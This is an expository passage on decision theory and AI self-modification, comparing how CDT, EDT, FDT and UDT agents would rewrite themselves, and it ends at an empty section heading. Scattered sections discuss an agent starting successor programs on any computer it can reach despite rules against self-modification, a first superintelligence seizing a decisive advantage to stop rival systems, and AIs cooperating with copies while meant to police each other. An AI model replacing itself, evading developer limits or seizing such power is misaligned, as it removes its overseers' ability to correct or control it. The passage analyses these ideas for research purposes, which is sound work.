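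Simon Huttegger developed a version of the tickle defense in which the agent keeps revising its expectations about its own act as it deliberates. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), this deliberation always leads to the same conclusion in Newcomb's problem, but reconciling EDT with CDT in Death in Damascus requires further, questionable assumptions.

An EDT agent also refuses to pay if it is certain that it will refuse, because it cannot calculate what follows from an act it gives zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce's objection to relying on this, which is that EDT does not guide the agent's choice if someone else has to identify the right act and convince the agent that it will perform it.

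A better defense is available if the researcher makes her prediction by showing the message to a simulation of the agent. The simulation sees the message whether or not there is a scandal, so an agent that might be the simulation can no longer infer from its own refusal that there is a scandal. Suppose the agent cares about the real agent's money. If it reasons as a halfer, it expects to lose $100.2 million by paying and $0.6 million by refusing, the same figures as before the message. If it reasons as a thirder, it expects to lose about $100.1 million by paying and $1.2 million by refusing, so it refuses in either case. Like the simulation reply on behalf of CDT, this defense fails against a researcher who analyzes the code without running it.

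### Ahmed's replies

Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, has questioned how critics count winnings. He and Huw Price were responding to a case by Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, an oracle tells her truthfully whether she will win her bet. Whatever the oracle says, she then prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because she expects to win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $0.70 per game, while always betting on the Yankees would earn her an average of $0.70.

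Ahmed and Price reply that the case is subtly incoherent and that the average covers the wrong group of bets. People who bet on the Red Sox did better both among those who heard they would win and among those who heard they would lose. A defender of EDT can make the same point about evidential blackmail. Among agents that receive the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million.

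Ahmed and Price compare agents with the same information, but agents that pay receive the message 249 times as often. Causal decision theorists similarly claim that one-boxers and two-boxers face different boxes, and they compare agents whose boxes have the same contents. Sjölander complains that writers on decision theory often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and he includes XOR blackmail among the problems on which they have reached no consensus. An EDT agent deciding whether to self-modify, however, uses EDT's own measure of performance. If it chooses its program before any message arrives, it compares $100.2 million with $0.6 million. Ahmed and Price's argument can defend paying once the message has arrived, but it gives the agent no reason to remain an EDT agent until then.

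Ahmed has also constructed cases against CDT. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that these cases support EDT but holds that Newcomb cases support CDT, and concludes that a new theory is needed to give the right answer in all of them.

### Modifying oneself for the sake of good news

If EDT agents manage the news, one might expect them to rewrite themselves just because doing so would be a good sign. An EDT agent does this when it patches itself against retro-blackmail. The patch has no effect on the researcher's prediction, and the agent installs it because of what the installation indicates about the copy. A critic who approves of this patch but objects to news management in general needs a way to tell useful correlations from useless ones, which EDT does not provide.

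Everitt and colleagues describe a case where the correlation is useless. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and causes unpleasant side effects. The agent may meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting, and it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An action-evidential agent sees the doctor. A policy-evidential agent reasons that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. An agent that chooses a successor also chooses a whole policy, so it might install a program that never pets kittens and then skip the doctor too.

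The tickle defense works better here than it does against blackmail. The parasite affects how the agent feels about cats. If the agent knows that it is installing the program because of a calculation that an infected EDT agent would also make, the installation is no evidence about whether it is infected.

Another worry is that an agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rained. Everitt and colleagues answer that their agents would not adopt such a plan, because they would not carry it out once it was raining. This answer no longer applies if the agent can install a successor that will carry out the plan. Whether rain then seems less likely depends on what the agent takes as its evidence. If it assumes that its behavior will fit the plan whatever the weather, rain becomes improbable, because rainy futures contain an act it would hardly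 ever perform. If its evidence is only that it has installed a certain program, as in the formula above, rain is as likely as before.

An EDT agent can also see rewriting itself as bad news. In a problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take either $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it take the other option, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent that is almost certain it will take the $1 sees taking the $100 as a sign that a cosmic ray has struck. It expects taking the $100 to leave it $900 poorer, so it takes the $1, as it predicted.

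The same reasoning could stop an EDT agent from protecting itself. If it believes that it would install a patch only after a cosmic ray had damaged it, it will treat installing even a useful patch as evidence of damage. If repairing that damage would cost more than the patch is worth, it won't install the patch. A CDT agent would ignore the correlation and install it.

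## Functional and updateless decision theorists and self-modification

CDT and EDT agents want to rewrite themselves because each can foresee making a choice that it would now accept a loss to prevent. Supporters of FDT and UDT claim that agents following those theories are never in this position. Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim cautiously, calling FDT reflectively stable "so far as we know" and only in fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behavior and not its reasoning.

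### Nothing left to precommit to

*Counterfactual mugging* is the standard illustration. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Suppose that she makes her prediction after the toss, that she is right 99% of the time, and that the coin has landed tails.

CDT and EDT agents refuse. The $10,000 was available only on heads, so paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, the two dispositions looked very different:

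- Disposed to pay: 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900
- Disposed to refuse: 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50

With enough notice, either agent would spend up to $4,850 to bind itself to paying, but after seeing tails it would spend up to $100 to get out of that commitment.

A UDT agent pays without binding itself. Yudkowsky gives a formula for FDT, in its policy-choosing form, that shows why. In slightly simplified notation, it is

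Q(s) = π\*(s), where π\* is the policy π that maximizes Σ P(Q = π ▷ o) × U(o)

Here Q is the agent's decision function, s is what it observes, and P(Q = π ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o on the supposition that Q returns the policy π. The agent finds the best policy using its *prior*, the beliefs it started with before observing s, and then looks up what that policy prescribes for s. Seeing tails therefore affects which part of the policy the agent carries out, but not which policy is best.

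The agent therefore gains nothing by precommitting. Any plan it could bind itself to is already among the policies it compares, so if the plan were better than π\*, the agent would have chosen it. After each new observation, the agent repeats the same calculation with the same prior and gets the same answer. Building a successor doesn't help either, because in a fair problem a successor affects the outcome only through the policy it follows.

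An FDT agent's policy also covers whether to modify itself partway through a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an FDT agent that receives a blackmail letter demanding $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage. The blackmailer targets only agents she expects to pay, but she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing therefore costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses, even though it knows she has made a mistake this time. It also would not temporarily turn itself into a CDT agent, because an agent that did so would pay, and she would blackmail it every time. If her error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the FDT agent would pay.

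### Why timeless decision theory would still rewrite itself

*Timeless decision theory* (TDT), a 2010 forerunner of FDT, also treats a choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places. Unlike UDT, it updates on what the agent has observed before the agent chooses.

This makes no difference in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues the agent only if she expects it to pay her in the city. Yudkowsky explains that an agent already in the city can imagine its function returning "don't pay" and work out the consequences. The driver would have foreseen that output and left the agent in the desert, so the agent pays.

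In counterfactual mugging, the output of the agent's decision function doesn't affect the coin. A TDT agent that has seen tails holds the coin at tails in every counterfactual it considers. This rules out the $10,000, so it refuses to pay. Before the toss, it would have paid to bind itself to paying, just as a CDT or EDT agent would. TDT is therefore unstable, and TDT agents would rewrite themselves to stop updating.

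FDT avoids this because, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent that observes something new changes which output it imagines varying. When it sees tails, it considers what its function returns in response to tails, but still assigns heads its original probability of one half. The predictor's forecast depends on that output, so the agent still takes the $10,000 into account.

### The prior has to stay fixed

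The stability argument assumes that the agent never replaces its prior with its current beliefs. If it did so after seeing tails, it would refuse to pay, and its earlier self would have had a reason to prevent the replacement.

The argument does not establish whether the prior is a good one. In the example, an agent pays if its prior probability of heads is above about 1%. An agent that started out almost certain of tails would refuse and be just as stable. Like Son-of-CDT's cutoff, UDT's prior is a permanent vantage point that the agent has no wish to revise.

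An agent that keeps its prior can still use evidence. The philosopher MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that someone whose prior favored avocado sandwiches should still choose hummus after tasting both and preferring hummus. Abram Demski, a researcher who replied to the critique, agrees that they should choose hummus. A policy can prescribe a different act for each state of information, and "eat whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected value under the prior than "eat avocado regardless". Updating and following the best policy usually lead to the same act, but they differ when someone else responds to what the agent would have done on other evidence.

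### Acts that are knowingly bad

MacAskill's main example is a case in which FDT's advice looks disastrous. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted it would take Right. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from its example.

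FDT recommends Left. A policy of taking Left leads to burning to death with probability 10⁻²⁴, while a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left therefore has the lower expected loss unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls **Guaranteed Payoffs**, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would bring should take the act with the best result. Schwarz makes the same objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and is certain never to be blackmailed again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz replies that this man has already been threatened, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of his options.

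Demski answers that taking Left is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a procedure that would predictably put agents into it. A procedure for putting agents in front of this bomb would almost never select one that takes Left. Defenders of FDT compare an agent that takes Left and still faces the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. The comparison is imperfect, because the gambler's money is already gone, whereas the agent can still save its life by paying $100. Critics consider this difference decisive, but defenders reply that the type of agent that would pay is the type for whom the predictor leaves a bomb.

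The verdict also depends on what the simulated agent saw, a detail that the story omits and a commenter on the critique asks about. If it saw an empty Left box, its choice reveals nothing about what the agent does on seeing a bomb, and UDT recommends Right. If it saw a bomb, an agent that sees one might be the simulation, and by taking Left it would burn so that the real agent could save $100. A selfish agent has no reason to do this. UDT in effect requires an agent to care about its copies. This is awkward advice for people but less so for an AI, whose designers need not make it selfish.

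In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT tells him to have children, while a CDT agent in his place stays childless and is happier. A commenter replied that if every ancestor had reasoned perfectly in this way, the story would require an endless line of fathers. Schwarz says he had an imperfect correlation in mind, and sees no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

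He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on the blackmail case from neutral premises. He also allows that selfish agents might do better with FDT over their whole lifetimes, but he prefers to compare theories on each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. None of these cases shows that FDT is unstable. An FDT agent looking at the bomb does not wish it were a CDT agent, so if the critics are right, FDT is mistaken but still stable.

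### When FDT agents would rewrite themselves

FDT is not stable under self-modification when someone responds to the agent's reasoning. If an FDT agent expects to meet the mind reader who pays followers of EDT, it will become an EDT agent because FDT recommends doing so. Schwarz concludes that an engineer who expected people to punish FDT agents would be wise not to build one.

Such cases don't count against FDT in particular, but they mean its stability depends on the agent's surroundings. An FDT agent will keep its theory only if it expects to gain little by changing how it reasons.

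It is also unclear which problems count as fair. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence on the agent's behavior Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. If they mean dependence in the sense of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, causal decision theorists will again object that Newcomb's problem is unfair. Schwarz grants that FDT agents do best in many fair problems on one reading of "fair", but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

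Demski avoids the word "fair" by considering only single-player games, drawn as a tree of chance events and choices with a payoff at the end of each path. In these games UDT is optimal in the sense that it selects the policy with the highest expected payoff under the agent's prior. Such a tree cannot represent rewards that depend on how the player reasons. The restriction also excludes multiplayer games and uncertainty about mathematics, and Demski says that FDT was meant to draw attention to the difficult logical cases.

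### Supposing that a function returned something else

FDT and UDT agents also need *logical counterfactuals*, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) explains the difficulty. Let f be a deterministic decision function that always finds the best act, and suppose that the best act in situation x is b, so f(x) = b. To discover this, the agent must compare b with some other act c by asking what would happen if f(x) = c, even though f(x) = c is logically false.

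Schwarz raises several problems with such suppositions. In ordinary mathematics, everything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT returned "take both boxes" when it does not, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities would also become incoherent, since it would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes. It is also unclear what else the agent should hold constant. If imagining a different answer to one problem also changes FDT's answer to another, the agent might choose an act in the first problem because of the advantages of a different act in the second.

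Researchers have formalized special cases. Yudkowsky describes two methods:

- **Causal graphs with logical nodes.** Someone adds the function's output to an ordinary causal graph, and the agent intervenes on it. No general procedure exists for building such graphs, and Yudkowsky is unsure whether they can represent anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places.
- **Proofs.** The agent takes "Q returns π" as a premise and derives what follows. Programmers can run this method, and have used it to simulate agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it gives strange results in some cases.

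There was still no general method in 2026. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search*, a post from that year, represents Newcomb's problem as a program that runs the agent's policy twice, which is again a case of one algorithm running in two places.

This gap affects the stability claim because an agent evaluates its own replacement with the same counterfactuals. If it later adopts a better method of evaluating counterfactuals, it may rank policies differently and regret its earlier choice. So the argument has to assume that the agent's method stays fixed, along with its prior.

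### What counts as running the same function

Even a perfect theory of logical counterfactuals would need to identify which parts of the world compute the agent's function. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where the ordinary one shows a minus. The two machines compute the same function if the sign means "positive" there, but different functions if it means "negative". Nothing in the circuits settles which reading is right, so FDT's advice about a predictor could depend on how someone chooses to read the predictor's symbols.

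MacAskill also points out that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like their decision function. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor only asks where people come from. FDT would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. He argues that it would do the same in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. If a simple physical cause gradually became more like a predictor, FDT's advice would switch at some arbitrary point.

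*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by assuming that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. One-boxing follows from that assumption, but MacAskill asks when it holds. Demski thinks the indeterminacy threatens other theories as well. CDT, for example, needs a causal graph, which its defenders usually take as given. The sudden switch is less troubling, since any theory that maximizes expected utility can reverse its advice after a tiny change in a probability.

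Demski has also suggested that FDT's supporters could accept taking both boxes when the predictor relies on nationality. MacAskill replies that this would give up much of the original motivation for FDT. The theory would still be stable, because a predictor who considers only nationality would ignore any change an agent made to itself. The calculator problem is also less pressing when the forecast comes from an exact copy of the agent's program running on similar hardware than when it comes from a program with a quite different design.

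### Ignoring the results of calculations

An agent can be updateless about coin flips and still update on mathematics. Demski (2015) argues in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* that such an agent would rewrite itself. In his example, a bettor called Sandy and a predictor called Omega bet on distant digits of π. Neither knows the digit when they bet, but both can calculate it later. Omega can't force Sandy to pay, so it bets with her only if it predicts that she will pay when she loses.

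Suppose each bet wins Sandy $120 or loses her $100, and is worth $10 to her on average. If the bets were on coin flips, she would pay her losses, because paying is part of the best policy by her prior. With digits, she eventually calculates the answer. If she has lost, the case in which she won turns out to be a contradiction, so her improved estimate of the policy gives it no weight. Paying then looks like losing $100 for nothing, and she refuses. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet. Sandy would do better to rewrite herself to keep judging policies by her original estimates.

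Demski proposes treating the results of calculations like observations. The agent starts with a crude prior about which sets of statements will turn out to be contradictory. In his example, a check has a 25% chance of finding a contradiction at the first step, and the chance halves at each later step, so the total chance is 50%. A policy specifies an act for every pattern of results. The agent judges policies across all these patterns, including mathematically impossible ones, and never revises that judgment. This is called *logical updatelessness*. An agent can also achieve it by giving a small, fixed amount of computing power to the part of itself that chooses the policy.

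Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, pointed out that such an agent faces the earlier dilemma about how much to calculate before it commits. It risks a terrible policy if it thinks too little, but thinking too much can weaken its position against others.

Suppose two similar players face the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, and one has enough computing power to simulate the other and learn its move. Once the stronger player knows the move, its own choice is no longer evidence about the other's, and it gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. The weaker player can foresee this and defects too. Each gets 1, though both would have received 2 if the stronger player had not simulated the weaker one.

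Bargaining creates the same problem. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and one has committed to demanding $90. If the other works out that this commitment exists before choosing its own policy, it will accept $10. It might have deterred the demand if it had already committed to refusing anything below $50. Each developer therefore has an incentive to make its AI commit after less thought than would otherwise be wise, and if both AIs commit early to demanding $90, neither gets anything. Dai expects a damaging race to commit first and does not know how to avoid it.

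UDT doesn't specify how long an agent should think before choosing its policy. An agent that chose after a second's thought and one that chose after a year's could each be stable, and they could behave very differently.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

An agent that keeps its decision theory may still want to build a faster or larger version of itself, and must then judge whether the new program will reason soundly. Researchers say a design *tiles* if an agent with that design can approve successors that share it.

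Agents that rely on proof face the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent performs an act only if its formal system, T, proves that the act is safe, and it wants to build a successor that also uses T. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs to prove, within T, that whatever T proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves A, then A is true", then T also proves A. An agent that could prove T reliable could therefore prove that every act is safe, including disastrous ones. A consistent agent can prove this reliability only for weaker systems, so each generation would have to rely on a weaker system than the last.

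In his argument about Sandy, Demski sets this obstacle aside and assumes that an agent can reasonably predict what will happen if it rewrites itself. He does not expect to formalize reflective consistency without solving a probabilistic version of the tiling problem, or something close to it. The informal case for UDT's stability shows that an agent has nothing to gain from a successor with a different policy, but not how the agent could verify that a successor will follow the same one.

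## The argument for building a causal decision theorist

None of the theories discussed so far is ready to install, but the AI researcher Michael Cohen argues that developers don't need to wait. He says they should build an aligned AI that follows CDT, because it will find and install whatever program is best. He is more than 99% confident that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would bring about an "existential win", a future in which humanity has escaped the worst dangers of AI.

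### The four steps

Cohen imagines developers writing code for an agent that receives observations and performs acts. The code determines which act the agent performs after each possible history. His argument has four steps:

1. If the choice of code can affect the world only through the acts the agent selects, developers can do no better than code that follows CDT.
2. If the code can affect the world in other ways, the best code depends on the details of that world. Other agents might have a vendetta against certain programs, for example.
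3. A CDT agent will take those details into account. If running its own program is not the best use of its hardware, it will shut itself down and start a different program.
4. The new program, Son-of-CDT, is by definition the one that turns the available energy, hardware and sensors into the most utility. Developers want exactly this program, so they should run a CDT agent and let it choose.

The best program may have no simple description, and developers might never manage to write it themselves. On Cohen's plan they don't have to.

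Step 1 follows from how CDT evaluates the installation of a program. If a program π matters only through its acts, then

P(o | do(run π)) = P(o | do(the acts that π selects))

so the best program is one that always selects the act with the best expected effects. An FDT agent would do equally well under this condition. When nothing else depends on what its decision function returns, it imagines the same consequences as a CDT agent and makes the same choices. Step 1 therefore establishes that CDT is good enough in such a world, but not that it is better than FDT.

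The condition can fail even when nobody is predicting the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* mentions an agent that might overheat if it chooses an act that takes a lot of computation. Its program then affects the world through heat as well as acts. Step 3 implies that a CDT agent should switch to a program that computes less. But it will see the need only if its model of the world includes its own circuits, and the usual causal graph leaves them out.

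Developers also tend to run many copies of a program, so their choice of code determines what all the copies do. This causes less trouble for CDT than the twin Prisoner's Dilemma suggests, provided the copies have the same aligned goals. If both twins care about the total payoff, that total is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating adds 1 whatever the other twin does, so CDT agents cooperate. They can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies earn 10 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. If each CDT copy expects the other to choose B, both will choose B and earn 1. They would have earned 10 if the developers had written "choose A" into the program.

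### Trusting the parent's choice

Son-of-CDT is hard to predict, and no independent argument favors it. One reply is that developers don't need to understand it. If they trust an agent's decisions, they should trust its decision to replace itself, and if they don't, they have a problem whether or not it replaces itself. Choosing a successor is one decision among many, and developers won't be able to check most of the others in advance either.

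*Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* similarly argues that a human-level reasoner would correctly handle self-improvement in general, as a special case of deciding under uncertainty about logic. Researchers will therefore probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and can probably delegate it safely.

These arguments are partly about how researchers should spend their time. Cohen would move effort from decision theory to problems that he thinks nobody can avoid when building an aligned AI. These include connecting the goals that developers specify to the concepts in the system's own model of the world, and getting the system to reason well about a world that contains it. The commenter who replied about trust accepts that a poor decision theory does some harm, but finds it more urgent to learn how a system can search for plans and learn from limited data in an aligned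 way. The commenter's reasons are that failure there seems fatal by default and that progress on decision theory would not help much.

The reply about trust works only if trust is all or nothing. Developers might trust an agent's judgment about what its acts will cause and still think that it overlooks something. A false belief about the stock market costs a CDT agent money by its own reckoning, so the agent has a reason to correct the belief. But if CDT is wrong to ignore correlations that an act does not cause, the agent will also ignore them when it chooses its successor. Yudkowsky compares decision theories to utility functions. An agent with the wrong goals does not acquire the right ones by becoming more capable, and a CDT agent that improves itself becomes Son-of-CDT rather than an FDT agent.

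Soares and Fallenstein partly agree with Cohen. They write that CDT's flaws would not matter if self-modifying CDT agents converged on good decision procedures, but retro-blackmail leads them to think that such agents do not.

### Best by the causal standard

In step 4, Son-of-CDT is the best program by definition, but that definition ranks programs by the causal effects of running them. Someone who thinks logical or evidential connections also matter can reject this ranking without disputing anything Cohen says about how a CDT agent would behave.

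Cohen replies that the different standards should agree in practice. As far as he can tell, developers choosing a program are not in a strange decision problem, and he asks what non-causal consequences building a CDT agent would have. One critic answered that the AI would miss out on cooperation with agents too distant for causal contact, and that it might face Newcomb-like problems during its development, when people can run its code to predict it.

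Developers could also face a twin dilemma. Suppose two similar companies each secretly choose whether to build an AI that will cooperate with the other company's AI or one that will defect. The payoffs match the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each company cares only about its own payoff, and neither AI can inspect the other. A director who reasons causally treats the other company's choice as fixed and builds the defector. A director who reasons evidentially builds the cooperator if she thinks the other company is more than 75% likely to choose as she does. The two directors can disagree about which AI is best even if they agree about every physical fact.

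Cohen denies that the evidential director has found a real consequence of her choice. He argues that when a person changes how she makes decisions, she changes which algorithm her brain runs, but not what any algorithm returns, which is a matter of mathematics. He accepts that this commits him to defecting against his own twin, although he would rather be someone who cooperated. His critic answers that cooperating does not require changing mathematics. The critic adds that people in a deterministic universe cannot change the future either, but they still have reason not to walk off a cliff.

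That exchange repeats the dispute over Newcomb's problem. The argument for building a CDT agent cannot settle that dispute, because step 4 already assumes the causal answer.

### Before the agent has replaced itself

Even developers who accept the causal standard may have a reason not to install a CDT agent. By that standard, son-of-CDT is the best program to run from the moment the AI chooses it, but the developers choose earlier, when they can still influence more of what will happen.

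Suppose developers install a program at 6am, a 99% accurate predictor scans it at 6:30, the AI can rewrite itself at 7am, and it faces Newcomb's problem at 9am. If they install a CDT agent, its successor will treat the 6:30 scan as settled, take both boxes, and average $11,000. A program that takes only the opaque box would average $990,000. The developers' choice at 6am causes this $979,000 difference, so by CDT's own standard they should not install a CDT agent.

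Cohen grants that the agent will have the usual problems of CDT until it builds its successor. He expects this period to be short, and thinks the first agent's behavior will not matter once a better one takes over. But even in a short period, someone could save a copy of the agent and use it to make predictions years later. The period might also be long, because developers test a system before they release it and may wait a long time before letting it rewrite itself.

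A rule against rewriting itself might not stop an agent from creating a successor. Cohen finds the term "self-modification" misleading because an agent can only create other agents and shut itself down. A very capable agent could start its successor on any computer it can reach. This supports his claim that a CDT agent will eventually replace itself, but the agent must first become capable enough to do this.

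Developers could avoid the gap by moving the cutoff back to their own decision and building an agent that follows the policy with the best expected causal effects as of 6am. Such an agent needs no logical counterfactuals, so it keeps much of the simplicity that makes CDT attractive. But it is not a plain CDT agent, and the developers would have written Son-of-CDT themselves instead of leaving it to the AI.

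In *christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript from an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that causal decision theorists would not recommend making an AI that uses CDT, because making one has bad consequences. He considers the dispute between philosophers and AI researchers over updatelessness largely semantic, because philosophers want to know what makes an act right, while AI researchers want to know what to program. He thinks that anyone who concentrated on what to program would favor something more updateless.

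Some philosophers describe this distinction as one between a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes a decision rational, and a *decision procedure*, which an agent follows when it decides. Someone can accept CDT as a criterion and conclude from it that machines should follow a different procedure. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, reported Christiano's view and wondered whether it was too charitable to philosophers. A reader sympathetic to CDT replied that they, too, would not build AI systems that consistently follow it.

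Cohen can accept most of this, since he also expects a CDT agent to be the wrong program to keep running. Agreement on updatelessness also leaves open whether the agent should judge its policies causally or evidentially. Christiano treats that as a separate question, on which everyone is fairly uncertain. Shlegeris notes that a CDT agent asked to program an AI would give it Son-of-CDT, which differs from UDT.

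### What each designer would build

Designers who follow different decision theories can recommend different programs for the same machine:

| Designer follows | Program the designer would build | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | One whose policy has the best causal effects from installation onward | Anyone who examines the program later will respond to what it would do |
| EDT | One whose installation is the best news, given what the designer has observed | Installing it is also evidence about earlier forecasts and about what similar designers build |
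| FDT | One that carries out the best policy as judged by the designer's prior | The designer's choice and a forecast of it may depend on the same function, even if the designer knows the forecast |

CDT, EDT and FDT can favor different designs. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster who is 99% accurate predicted which program a designer would install on Tuesday, and put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected a one-boxer. The program will choose on Wednesday. A CDT designer treats the contents of the box as settled and builds a two-boxer, while EDT and FDT designers build a one-boxer. If the designer looks inside on Tuesday morning and sees the million, an EDT designer builds a two-boxer instead, but an FDT designer still builds a one-boxer.

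A CDT, EDT or FDT designer who expected others to examine the agent and respond would not build a CDT agent that could never replace itself. A CDT designer could accept a CDT agent that is free to replace itself, as long as nobody examines or copies it before it does. EDT and FDT designers could accept it too if they also thought that nothing depended on an earlier forecast or a similar choice elsewhere. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether such forecasts and choices exist and how much depends on them.

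Designers who are unsure which theory is right might also compare how much they would lose by choosing wrongly. In the Monday example, building a one-boxer costs $1,000 by the causal standard, while building a two-boxer costs $979,000 by the evidential one. If dollars count equally under both standards, a designer who gives the evidential standard slightly more than one chance in a thousand of being right should build the one-boxer. However, it is open to dispute whether losses can be compared across decision theories in this way.

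### Whether CDT is easier to specify

Cohen supports his case for CDT by arguing that nobody has fully defined an FDT agent. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives this argument some support. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had understood FDT as roughly an updateless version of CDT. Demski described it as a framework whose members may or may not be updateless. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought it was meant to be updateless but to leave open whether an agent should use counterfactuals or conditional probabilities.

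Their colleague Scott Garrabrant separated three choices: whether an agent identifies with its algorithm or its physical body, whether it reasons causally or evidentially, and whether it is updateless. He thinks FDT is mostly about identifying with the algorithm. Demski thinks the other two choices are still unsettled. He also asks which prior an updateless agent should use, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a series of partly coherent beliefs.

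These details affect what an agent does. Suppose one twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma sees a red wall and the other sees a blue wall. An FDT agent that imagines changing only its response to red may leave its response to blue as it was, and so defect. *In the authors' preferred formalization of FDT, agents actually iterate over policies* describes how to repair simple versions of both FDT and UDT by having the agent choose all its responses together. If each twin was equally likely to see either color, the agent then cooperates, because cooperating on both colors averages a payoff of 2, cooperating on only one averages 1.5, and defecting on both averages 1.

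CDT has gaps too, because what a CDT agent does depends on where it gets its causal graph. Demski suggests that an agent that learned its graph from experience would take one box against a perfect predictor. The contents of the box would match its choice in every experiment, so it would find no evidence that its choice did not cause them. If the predictor was no better than the agent at foreseeing the agent's choice, the agent would learn to take both boxes. Demski admits that his assumptions about how a CDT agent learns are contentious. If he is right, developers trying to build a two-boxer could end up with a one-boxer. The successor's cutoff would also be less certain, because it depends on the parent believing that its choice does not affect earlier predictions.

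CDT still has an advantage in everyday engineering. Soares and Fallenstein observe that statistics and economics already use it in the form of "potential outcomes", and that many narrow AI systems use it implicitly. These uses mostly involve decisions on which all three theories agree, so they give developers little guidance about how a CDT agent should draw its causal graph when someone is predicting it.

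### A first AI without rivals

Critics expect agents that follow LDT to exploit Son-of-CDT in bargaining. Cohen's fallback argument is that the first superintelligent AI, if free to act as it sees fit, will gain a decisive advantage and stop anyone from building a system that could challenge it. If developers limit it, it must still be able to stop such systems, because otherwise it has not secured the future. He argues that a better decision theory would gain it nothing more in either case. He concedes that resting his case on this argument would be a considerable retreat.

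The fallback protects a CDT agent by removing everyone who could exploit it. This would not work if several developers built comparable systems at about the same time. It also would not protect the agent from someone who uses its original source code before it has secured its position, or let it gain from cooperating with agents it can never reach.

Yudkowsky agrees that CDT might be acceptable in a first system, but he has a much more limited system in mind. He thinks it should carry out a bounded task that is just enough to keep the next AI, an unaligned one built perhaps three months later, from destroying the world. Developers could plausibly use CDT for this if the system met three conditions:

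- It thinks only about things close to it in space, time and probability.
- It is not superintelligent in every domain.
- It cannot freely modify itself, so it keeps these limits.

He considers CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects, such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He doesn't think anyone should attempt such a project with their first system anyway.

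Cohen and Yudkowsky would both call their systems CDT agents, but the designs are nearly opposite. Cohen's agent must be free to replace itself and able to predict how others will respond to its successor. Yudkowsky's agent must stay as its developers made it and avoid thinking about distant or improbable agents. It still has CDT's weaknesses, and its developers rely on its narrow task to keep it out of situations where they matter.

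Yudkowsky therefore thinks that developers should understand LDT even if they build a CDT system, because understanding it helps them see which restrictions the system needs. He compares two programmers who choose mergesort, a simple way to sort a list. He would trust the one who also understands quicksort, a more sophisticated method, and chose mergesort because it is easier to debug. He would be less inclined to trust the one who chose it because it was the best method she could grasp.

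A CDT system might also be easier to control. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant half-jokingly mentions the possibility of preferring tools that are not updateless and do not identify with their algorithm. Developers who want several AIs to police each other have a serious reason to consider this, but they would have to keep the AIs from modifying themselves. Cohen's plan would lose much of the benefit because son-of-CDT cooperates with copies made after its cutoff.

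### Leaving decision theory to the AI's own philosophy

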